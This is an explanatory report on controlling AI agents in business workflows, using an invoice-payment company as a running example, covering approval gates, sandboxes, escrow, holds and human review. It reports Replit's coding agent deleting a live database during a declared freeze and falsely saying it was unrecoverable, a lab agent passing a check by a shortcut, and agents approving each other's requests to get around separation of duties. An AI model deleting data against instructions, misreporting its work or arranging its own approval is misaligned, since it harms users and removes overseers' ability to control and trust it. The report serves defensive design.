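A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a program can touch. Of the 106 attacks the complete system stopped, the simple gate accounts for 64, the fuller division of roles for another 15 and the sandbox for 27. Separation of duties therefore explains only part of the drop. Much of the improvement beyond the simple gate came from least privilege, which the sandbox enforces whether or not the gate recognises a command as harmful.

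Tying approvals to exact content made no difference to these 117 cases, because it guards against changes made after approval. In the tests where something did change after approval, rechecking the content just before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%. An early version had allowed reuse, which Jing discovered only by running the tests, not by reviewing the design.

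The 11.1% refusal rate would be expensive in some businesses. If the invoice company's system refused that share of its 9,900 correct payments, and each refusal cost $50, the total would be about $55,000 a month, compared with the $30,000 it loses to errors with no checks. But all six refusals in the benchmark happened because the gate permitted work in places that the sandbox did not. An operator could presumably avoid most of them by making the two lists of permitted places match.

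### Telling the model to ask first

A much simpler approach is to instruct the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing tried this with Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra on a separate sample of 150 cases, running each one five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Even at settings meant to minimise randomness, the five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

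Jing's main figures, including the 78.1%, count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone will grant its own request. Some of the models counted as failures had therefore done roughly what the instruction required, and a person might have refused the request. Jing applies the same assumption to the gate, so it does not bias the comparison against the models, although the two samples differ. The result is strong evidence against letting an agent answer its own requests, but weaker evidence about what happens when a person answers them.

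Jing designed the system, wrote the cases and ran the tests alone, on one Windows computer. The tests included only 54 legitimate tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 5% to 22%. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation had predicted none of those five, so the close match between the totals is less reassuring than it looks. Early versions also lost log entries when several processes wrote at once, which would have left the auditor with an incomplete record. The cases are a fixed list, whereas a capable agent could learn from each refusal and try something else.

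I would not expect another operator to get 7.7%.

### When agents can approve one another

The benchmark leaves out collusion between agents, which may be the hardest problem for this structure. Microsoft's guidance, which Jing cites, gives the example of one agent that prepares financial transactions and another that validates them. Jing also quotes an analysis by the risk company Kovrr, according to which this separation is weak because agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

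This can happen without a conspiracy. If the preparing agent can start new agents, it can start one, give it the checker's role and tell it to approve the payment. The log then contains two names for one decision. The flexible form of separation also allows two agents to prepare payments and approve each other's. GAO concedes that separating duties can't absolutely prevent collusion among employees either. But an employee looking for an accomplice risks being reported, while an agent trained to be helpful may accept a plausible request from another agent.

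Requiring a second agent's approval is a weaker safeguard when the first agent can choose which agent to ask. Suppose an agent can send a bad payment to any of ten checkers, each of which wrongly approves it with probability 5%, independently of the others. If the agent keeps asking until one approves, the payment goes through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who added the extra checkers for safety would have made the bad payment about eight times as likely to go through.

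Most of these openings have fairly simple fixes:

- The gate chooses the checker, and a refusal stands until a person reopens the request.
- The preparing agent cannot create, instruct or reconfigure a checker.
- The checker takes the bill and the order from their original sources, without a covering message from the preparing agent.
- Approval is a credential that the gate can verify, because a gate that accepted plain text would let through false claims of approval like those in Zhang's study.

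These measures stop an agent from arranging its own approval, but they don't ensure that the checker catches errors. A checker built on the same model as the preparing agent may miss the same errors. For changes to bank details and very large payments, at least one of the preparer and the checker should be a person.

### Legislatures and courts for agents

Jing compares the planner, gate and executor to the Three Departments of imperial China, which drafted, reviewed and carried out government business, but treats the comparison only as inspiration. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, takes the political analogy much more literally. Ruan objects to systems in which the same agent plans, carries out and evaluates its actions, and proposes dividing every task among a legislative branch that sets the task's rules, an executive branch that does the work within them, and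 a judicial branch that verifies the result before release.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies this division of authority to agents that belong to different owners. The agents propose rules and vote on them, and the rules become smart contracts, programs that run as written on a blockchain. Ordinary software does the work within those contracts. People act as judges and write the foundational rules, which the agents cannot change. Every agent is traceable to an owner who bears the penalties for what it does. The agents can decide what work to do but not how the system scores them.

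When a buyer's agent deals with a supplier's agent, neither company can impose its own gate on the other, but public rules would let both see what their agents had agreed to. Ruan and Zhang point out that rules are also easier to inspect than a model's reasoning.

But people may not understand a rule just because it is published, and agents could write contracts much faster than people can read them. One of the system's built-in agents translates each agreement into code, so a mistranslation could become binding. Ruan and Zhang's design places trust in such agents, and they leave reducing that trust to future work. They also describe unconstitutional legislation as impossible in their system, which seems too strong. Software can enforce only the limits that someone has expressed as a test, and a contract cannot confirm by itself that the goods reached the warehouse.

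The incentives are uncertain too, since three copies of one model may lack the rivalry that Madison relied on. AgentCity tries to supply a motive through deposits, reputations and penalties for owners, and assumes that most owners are reasonable. Penalties may not deter a thief who is hard to find. Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's proposal relies on NetX's own blockchain and token, which is a reason to want independent tests. Ruan's main example, settling cross-border payments, is a design exercise.

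The invoice company owns all of its agents and can write their rules itself, so a legislature of agents would mostly give it another source of bad rules. It does need one part of the proposal, the requirement that whoever operates under the rules must not be able to change them, which Clark and Wilson had already set in 1987. A short rule file that two employees must edit together would be enough.

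## Holding actions and money until they are checked

A second employee can stop a bad payment only before it goes out, so a hold has to delay each payment until someone has checked it.

### Escrow in an ordinary sale

Escrow lets strangers trade when the buyer doesn't want to pay before seeing the goods and the seller doesn't want to ship before seeing the money. Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020) defines it as an arrangement in which one person delivers money or property to a third person, who holds it until a specified event happens or someone meets a set condition.

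For example, a company might buy a used forklift for $12,000 from a seller it has never dealt with. On the website Escrow.com, following the steps in *How general merchandise escrow works*, the sale would go like this:

1. The buyer and seller agree on the price, the description, the delivery time and the number of days for inspection.
2. The buyer deposits the $12,000 with Escrow.com, which tells the seller that it has the money.
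3. The seller ships the forklift and provides tracking information, and Escrow.com verifies that it arrived.
4. The buyer inspects the forklift and accepts or rejects it.
5. If the buyer accepts, Escrow.com pays the seller. If there is a problem, it can refund some or all of the money.
6. If the two sides disagree, Escrow.com handles the dispute as a third party.

According to *How does Escrow.com protect me?*, the seller also gets paid if the inspection period runs out, so a buyer who forgets to inspect the purchase in effect accepts it.

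The tracking information shows that something arrived, but only the inspection shows whether it is a working forklift. The California Department of Real Estate describes the escrow holder as a neutral party who must strictly follow the instructions, so a holder told to release the money on delivery will do so even if the forklift has no engine. Similarly, if the invoice company pays once the warehouse confirms delivery, it avoids paying for missing goods but can still send the money to a false bank account.

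### Holding an action instead of money

An agent can do plenty of damage without spending anything, so an operator may also want to hold emails, file changes and database commands. There are several ways to do this:

| Method | For the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged change | A new supplier address waits in a queue until an employee applies it | Someone has to read the queue |
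| Delayed sending | An email to a supplier waits 30 minutes in an outbox | Useless if nobody looks in that time |
| Test copy | The agent reorganises a copy of the order database | The copy may differ from the real one |
| Cancellation window | Staff can cancel a scheduled payment until the bank sends it | The window may close before anyone notices |
| Rollback | The company restores yesterday's supplier records | The mistake has already taken effect |

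*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a system that puts an agent's file changes in a separate copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks the whole task and either applies everything or discards it. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the message might reveal the key. Because the system records which results came from which sources, it can trace the message back to the logs before sending it.

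Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. With no protection, the agent completed the forbidden action in all 45. Defences that the team built to imitate existing products and methods stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The real products might do better than the imitations. Tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval, which is probably the main drawback of holding actions.

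Rollback is the weakest method in the table because it starts after the harm. It can also erase colleagues' later work, so Waghmare and Sufi tested an alternative that removes only the agent's edit. This preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent's mistake, so an operator who checked only that the mistake was gone would count this as a success.

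The operator also needs to know what to roll back. If a false bank account sat in a supplier's record for a month, the company has to find every payment that used it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that very few systems can trace a bad record to the decisions it caused. Even fewer can reverse effects outside the system, such as payments.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

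In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reconstructs the error from an internal account of the event and people familiar with it.

In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros. The employee didn't delete the zeros. A second employee checked the entry and missed the error, and the bank processed it the next morning. Ninety minutes after the credit posted, a third employee noticed something wrong with the bank's account balances. Reversing the entry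 took several more hours, but no money left the bank.

Each layer contributed something different:

| Layer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Sanctions screen | Stopped four legitimate payments, which led staff to the backup screen |
| Maker and checker | Both missed the error |
| Wait until the next morning | Left time for another look, which apparently nobody took |
| Watch on account balances | Found the error after 90 minutes |
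| Entry between the bank's own accounts | Let the bank reverse it without an outsider's help |
| Limits on outgoing payments | Never came into play |

The third employee had the advantage of looking at the balances instead of the entry. The size of the error must have helped too, because the balances might not have looked odd to anyone if the client had received $28,000.

Citigroup told Fortune that it could not have executed an $81 trillion payment and that its preventative controls would have stopped any money leaving, according to Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. That is credible for a sum about 540 times the bank's market value, but smaller mistaken payments have left the bank. In 2020 Citigroup sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of a $7.8 million interest payment, which led to a two-year legal battle. The 2024 credit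 was about 90,000 times larger but far easier to fix, because it never left the bank's own books.

The easiest fix would have been a rule rejecting any manual entry whose amount differs from the original payment order. Backup routes tend to lack such rules because people build them for emergencies. If the invoice company's bank connection fails and staff upload payments from a spreadsheet, those payments need the same holds and limits as payments the agent makes.

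### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, the incident Huang uses as a case. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing should change, but he had only instructed the agent to follow it, and the software did not enforce it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and the live application. The agent's command therefore changed live data immediately, and nobody had a chance to cancel it.

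The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). The application was only a demo, but heise online puts his loss at about 100 hours of work. Unlike Citigroup's staff, who knew they could reverse their entry, Lemkin had to find out for himself that recovery was possible. An operator should practise restoring the data before giving an agent access to it, so that nobody has to ask the agent whether a backup exists.

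Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database and the published application uses another one, so the same deletion would destroy test data instead of live data.

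This moves the risk to publishing. A program that works on 20 sample customers may still corrupt the records of 20,000 real ones, so publishing is the step to hold and review. The separation also fails if the agent can find the live database's password. It suits a coding agent, which can do nearly all its work on a copy, better than the invoice agent, which eventually has to make real payments.

### Deposits that pay for broken promises

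Masad also promised Lemkin a refund, but a user might prefer not to depend on a voluntary refund. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company providing an agent put money in escrow before anyone uses it.

The provider writes each promise as a rule that a computer can check, such as "pay only these suppliers, and never more than $50,000 at a time". Formally, the rule is a function

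φ(T; θ) ∈ {satisfied, violated}

where T is the record of the agent's actions and θ holds the settings, here the supplier list and the limit. The provider deposits a reserve in a smart contract and sets a fixed payout for each promise. The contract stores a digest of the rule, so the provider can't quietly weaken it later.

A user who finds a violation has up to 30 days after the session to file a claim and put down a bond. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or altered, the user wins automatically, so the provider gains nothing by losing or altering it. Otherwise, the verifier runs the rule. If the agent broke it, the user gets the payout and the bond back; if not, the provider keeps the bond. If the verifier gives no verdict, the user can withdraw the claim and recover the bond after ten days.

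Hua and colleagues tested how well such rules detect violations on three benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data can trick it, τ³-bench simulates airline and retail customer service, and ClawsBench simulates office work. AgentDojo has a built-in check for successful attacks. For the other two, three language models labelled each run, and the team used the majority label. The team then extended the record-keeping on those two benchmarks, for instance by making the agent request approval in a structured form instead of in conversation.

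| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected with original records | Detected with fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not changed |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Total | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The headline figure of 79.8% is therefore the share of runs with violations in which the system detected at least one, not the share of all violations or of the money lost to them. AgentDojo also supplies 60% of the runs, and without it the figure falls to 59%. Some of AgentDojo's rules also depend on information an operator would not have in advance, such as one that forbids sending the specific phishing link used in an attack.

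The system also raised false alarms on 22 of the 298 runs without a violation (7.4%). In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the system flagged the email because the address was not on its list. If 1% of sessions contained a violation and users claimed every payout the rule allowed, these rates imply that about nine in ten payouts would go to people whose agent had kept its promise. Providers would presumably respond by narrowing their promises or reducing payouts.

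A fixed payout may also be much less than the loss, and Hua and colleagues don't work out how large payouts or reserves should be. A dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions to drain the reserve before real users make claims. Still, the deposit partly addresses Kolt's worry about incentives, because the provider could lose it even if the agent has nothing to lose.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that requires a repair attempt first, then uses a deposit to pay only for the damage that remains. In simulated database failures, the system cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. An ordinary escrow account run by one company covered the same losses. The blockchain matters only if the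 parties don't trust any one company to hold the deposit, so most businesses could start with a contract and a bank account.

### Escrow when agents buy and sell

Existing payment systems for agents differ in whether they hold the buyer's money before paying the seller. x402, a standard for paying over the web, lets an agent request data and pay for it in the same exchange. Its basic payment is irreversible, which is fine for a few cents of data but not for an expensive purchase such as a forklift. The Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, holds the buyer's money in a smart contract and lets the buyer reclaim it if the hold expires. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes both systems and proposes rules for coordinating such holds with a seller's own deadlines. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports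 that every job on the Agent Commerce Protocol, where agents sell services, goes through one shared escrow, which pays the seller after deducting platform and evaluator fees.

Card companies and banks tend to favour refunds. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect customers from charges caused by agent errors, as ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports. The customer must use a registered agent and, where possible, try to return the goods first. The agent must send American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. In October the company published a framework for recording those instructions, but the framework had no live integrations yet. In the UK, GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a live test in which donors set up recurring gifts to the charity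 Trussell through an agent. Donors can cancel at any time and have the same refund protection as for other Direct Debits.

All of these arrangements need someone to decide whether the agent or the seller did what it was supposed to. Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. A computer can check a price limit, but not whether these were the best shoes. American Express says claims may not be available when the instruction was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, but many of the instructions people give are subjective.

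Mohammadkhani and colleagues match the decision-maker to the purchase:

| What releases the money | Time to challenge | Typical purchases |
|---|---|---|
| A result anyone can verify on the blockchain | None | Digital assets |
| A receipt from software connected to the seller's system | About 24 hours | Shipped goods, travel |
| The seller's own statement | About 72 hours | Invoices, custom orders |
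| The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

In the two middle rows, the seller receives the money before the time to challenge runs out, so an invoice buyer's three days are only for seeking a refund. If the seller can't repay, the refund comes from a pool that the system's operator maintains. The proposal is a design with no measured results, and it comes from a company that would operate the system. A buyer with its own warehouse can protect itself better by releasing payment only when its own records show delivery.

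### How long to hold

A hold has to last long enough to finish the check and then cancel the action if necessary, and cancelling can be slow. At Citigroup the third employee took 90 minutes to notice the problem, so a one-hour cancellation window after posting would have closed too early.

The other side's deadline limits how long a hold can last. A shop may reserve stock for only an hour, and if the buyer's hold expires at the wrong moment, the shop could ship goods just as the buyer reclaims the money. Mohammadkhani and colleagues prevent this with the rule

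t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

where t_issue is the last moment the shop may commit to shipping, M is the time needed to complete the payment, t_h is when the hold expires, t_e is when the shop's reservation expires and δ allows for clocks that disagree. Their reference design has M under five minutes and δ at 30 seconds. If the reservation ends at 15:00, the hold could end at 14:59, and the shop would have to commit before 14:54.

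A hold also needs a rule for what happens when the time runs out. Escrow.com pays the seller, which is sensible because its time limit runs after the goods have arrived. The Commerce Payments Protocol lets the buyer take the money back, which is also sensible because its time limit runs before the seller has earned the money. For an agent's unchecked action, the default should be refusal, as in Jing's gate. Otherwise, the agent could get a payment released without approval by waiting.

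### Harms that money can't cover

Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers, damage to reputations and physical effects, because nobody can reliably cap such losses in advance or repair them. If the invoice agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, a refund can't undo the disclosure. Holding the email until it is checked could still prevent the leak, so approval in advance matters most for these actions.

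Holds also work poorly when the delay itself causes harm. An agent that spots a stolen company card shouldn't wait until Monday for permission to block it. The operator can often split the action, letting the agent block the card immediately but holding permanent cancellation for review.

### A hold on large invoice payments

The invoice company holds payments above $50,000 and payments to recently changed accounts. Suppose the agent proposes paying a supplier $60,000 for warehouse shelving, due in ten days. The hold could work like this:

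1. The gate puts the payment in a queue that the agent cannot edit, and the payment program cannot send it yet.
2. The warehouse confirms that the shelving arrived. An employee makes the usual phone call to the supplier.
3. Just before release, the gate checks the supplier record and the bill again, because a colleague may have paid the same bill by hand in the meantime.
4. If nobody has completed the checks within three working days, the payment goes to the finance manager. It never goes out just because the time has expired.
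5. After release, the bank sends the payment the next morning. Someone other than the employee who made the call compares that day's outgoing total with the approved payments before the bank's cut-off.

The company keeps its money while a payment is being checked, so it doesn't need an escrow service unless it has to pay a new supplier in advance. The delay does almost no harm if the bill isn't due yet, which is a good reason to have the agent propose large payments as soon as the bills arrive.

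The queue has to stay short, though. If the company holds 50 payments a month for three working days each, about seven are waiting at any time. If it lowered the threshold until it held 1,000 a month, about 143 would be waiting, and the employee would have to make a call every ten minutes, all day.

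## Making human review catch errors

A short queue gives the reviewer time to check each payment, but reviewers with plenty of time still approve bad work. Most operators depend on human review anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A payments clerk might approve a wrong amount because the agent marked the bill as matched, or stop looking for duplicates because the agent usually finds them.

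Wrong suggestions from an AI can make human reviewers much less accurate, even when the reviewers are experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

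Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an initial estimate from a tissue sample and then saw an AI system's advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make reversals of correct judgements more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right.

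People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), samples from the US Military Academy and the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. At the invoice company, the same pattern would mean more false alarms.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, and the bias was weaker or absent when experts did realistic work. But the radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts doing realistic work, so hiring experts doesn't fully solve the problem. Because the size of the effect varies, operators have to measure it in their own reviewers rather than rely on published figures.

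### Rare errors in plausible work

If 1% of payments are wrong, a clerk who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. The clerk also gets little practice finding errors, and a long run of good payments makes checking feel pointless.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find errors in an agent's work when nothing draws attention to them. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each, which a coding agent carried out. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the task's automatic checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a hidden error in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

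Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would have revealed little. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

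Reminders seemed to help, at least briefly. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that alertness fades quickly. An operator can create such reminders with seeded errors, which are known faults planted in the work to measure whether a check finds them.

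A review is worth its cost only if it catches enough errors. The invoice company expected its clerk to catch 80% of the errors in the riskiest 1,000 payments, which would save $14,400 a month for $6,350 in checking and false alarms. At a 39% catch rate, the same review would save $7,020, barely more than it costs. The experiment used Python programs rather than payments, and its catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the company should measure its own rate before relying on either 80% or 39%.

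### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Adding a second reviewer is an obvious remedy, and hospitals have tried it for decades. Many require two nurses to check a medicine, particularly a dangerous one, before a patient gets it.

In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five millilitres, right?"

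In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1.0%) and a primed check for 92.5%. Double-checking these doses was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21, where 1 means no difference).

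Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Nurses may have checked more carefully when they had a reason to, but the more careful nurses may also have been the ones who asked for a check.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. Together, these results give a rough estimate of 124 hours of checking for each error avoided, though the studies took place in different settings. That much checking might be reasonable for chemotherapy but excessive for vitamins.

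The wider evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which still defends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The two positions are compatible because few of the studies established whether the checks were independent. A hospital where only 1% of required checks are independent can't be used to judge whether independent checks work.

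The second check weakens for ordinary reasons. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Double-checking also spreads responsibility, so each nurse may expect the other to find the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a proper double-check.

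A second signature is weak evidence that a second person checked anything. At Citigroup, the employee who entered a mistaken $81 trillion transaction and the employee assigned to check it both approved it. If the invoice company wants two people to check a large payment, the second should start from the original bill, without seeing the first person's conclusion.

### When the work doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

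When the company reached its target after ten months, the total number of changes had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
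| Changes reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Accounting for the growth in volume, about four times as many changes went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. It is very unlikely that the number of changes that deserved a comment stayed at about three a month while the work doubled, though some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

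Other companies show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to all code, including code people wrote themselves.

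He and colleagues also looked for damage. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, and the share of changes that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. It would be easy to conclude that the missing reviews hadn't mattered. But a team reverts a defective change only if somebody notices the defect and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it:

revert share = d × s × r

Here d is the share of changes with a serious defect, s is the share of those defects that somebody notices, and r is the share of noticed defects that the team handles by reverting. If d is 4% and s and r are both 50%, the revert share is 1%. If d doubles to 8% and s halves to 25%, the revert share is still 1%, but three times as many defects per change go unnoticed.

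The flat share is good evidence against a sudden surge in changes so bad that colleagues had to undo them. It can't show whether slower damage is building up, such as security holes or code that nobody understands. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. The lost reviews may also never have caught much, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same defects.

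An operator can learn more by recording what each review changed. In a letter in The Business Times, Pan recommends that banks collect evidence on where human intervention catches material problems, where it changes the proposed action and where it only adds delay.

### What reviewers need

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, instead draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Their report for the research institute Data & Society names four conditions for effective oversight:

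- Knowledge: the reviewer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the reviewer can see and interpret the agent's steps as well as its result.
- Control: the reviewer can restrict the agent's tools and data, and require approval for particular actions.
- Timely intervention: the reviewer can pause, correct or stop the agent before errors build up.

Passi and Singh argue that the companies building agents focus on letting users intervene because a confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. Users need such an account to know when to pause the agent.

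In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. The agent passed only because that fly's speed happened to be close to the average, which put the result within the permitted margin. The team didn't discover the shortcut until they examined how the agent had produced the number.

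Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging at each moment of a walk. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick check for such work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so when both are plotted on a graph, one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

A small amount of well-chosen evidence, such as Ryo's graph, can save a reviewer from reading everything, but the graph doesn't reveal every error. For example, numbering starts at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will still look plausible.

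A complete log isn't much help if nobody can read it in time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents asked to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer this one question.

Passi and Singh warn that reviewers who lack these conditions may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they were in no position to prevent. Suppose the invoice company gives a clerk 30 seconds to review each payment and shows them only the agent's summary. If a bad payment goes out, the record will show that the clerk approved it, but may not include the manager who set the time limit.

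Fieldwork in one laboratory shows that an agent can pass a check of its output using a method that no scientist there would have accepted. It can't show how common these failures are.

### Designing the approval step

An operator first has to decide which items reach a person. The gate already handles the mechanical comparisons, so the clerk can focus on questions such as whether a handwritten bill says $1,500 or $7,500, or whether a consultant's vague description matches the work ordered. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human approval. Otherwise, a tired reviewer will make that decision by approving changes without reading them.

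For each item, the clerk should see the original bill, the order and the delivery record side by side. The agent's explanation can make the clerk rely on it too much. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. "The amount is on page 2, line 7" is therefore a better explanation than three fluent paragraphs on why the payment is correct, because the clerk can easily check it.

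It also helps if reviewers commit to an answer before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The clerk could type in the amount and the supplier from the bill, and the software would reveal the agent's version and highlight any difference. This gives one person some of the benefit of an independent double-check. It takes longer and is impractical for a 40-page analysis, but a reviewer can still write down roughly what the result should look like before opening it, as Ryo did with the fly's legs.

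Each reviewer's workload needs a firm limit. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking the riskiest 1,000 payments each month takes 100 hours, or about five hours every working day. That is probably close to the most one clerk can do attentively. If the agent starts sending 2,000 such payments a month, the company should add a reviewer or slow the agent down. Otherwise, the clerk will have only three minutes for each check, even though nobody has decided that three minutes is enough. The software can also record how long each approval takes. A run of four-second approvals strongly suggests that nobody is reading the bills, but slow approvals don't prove that the clerk is reading them.

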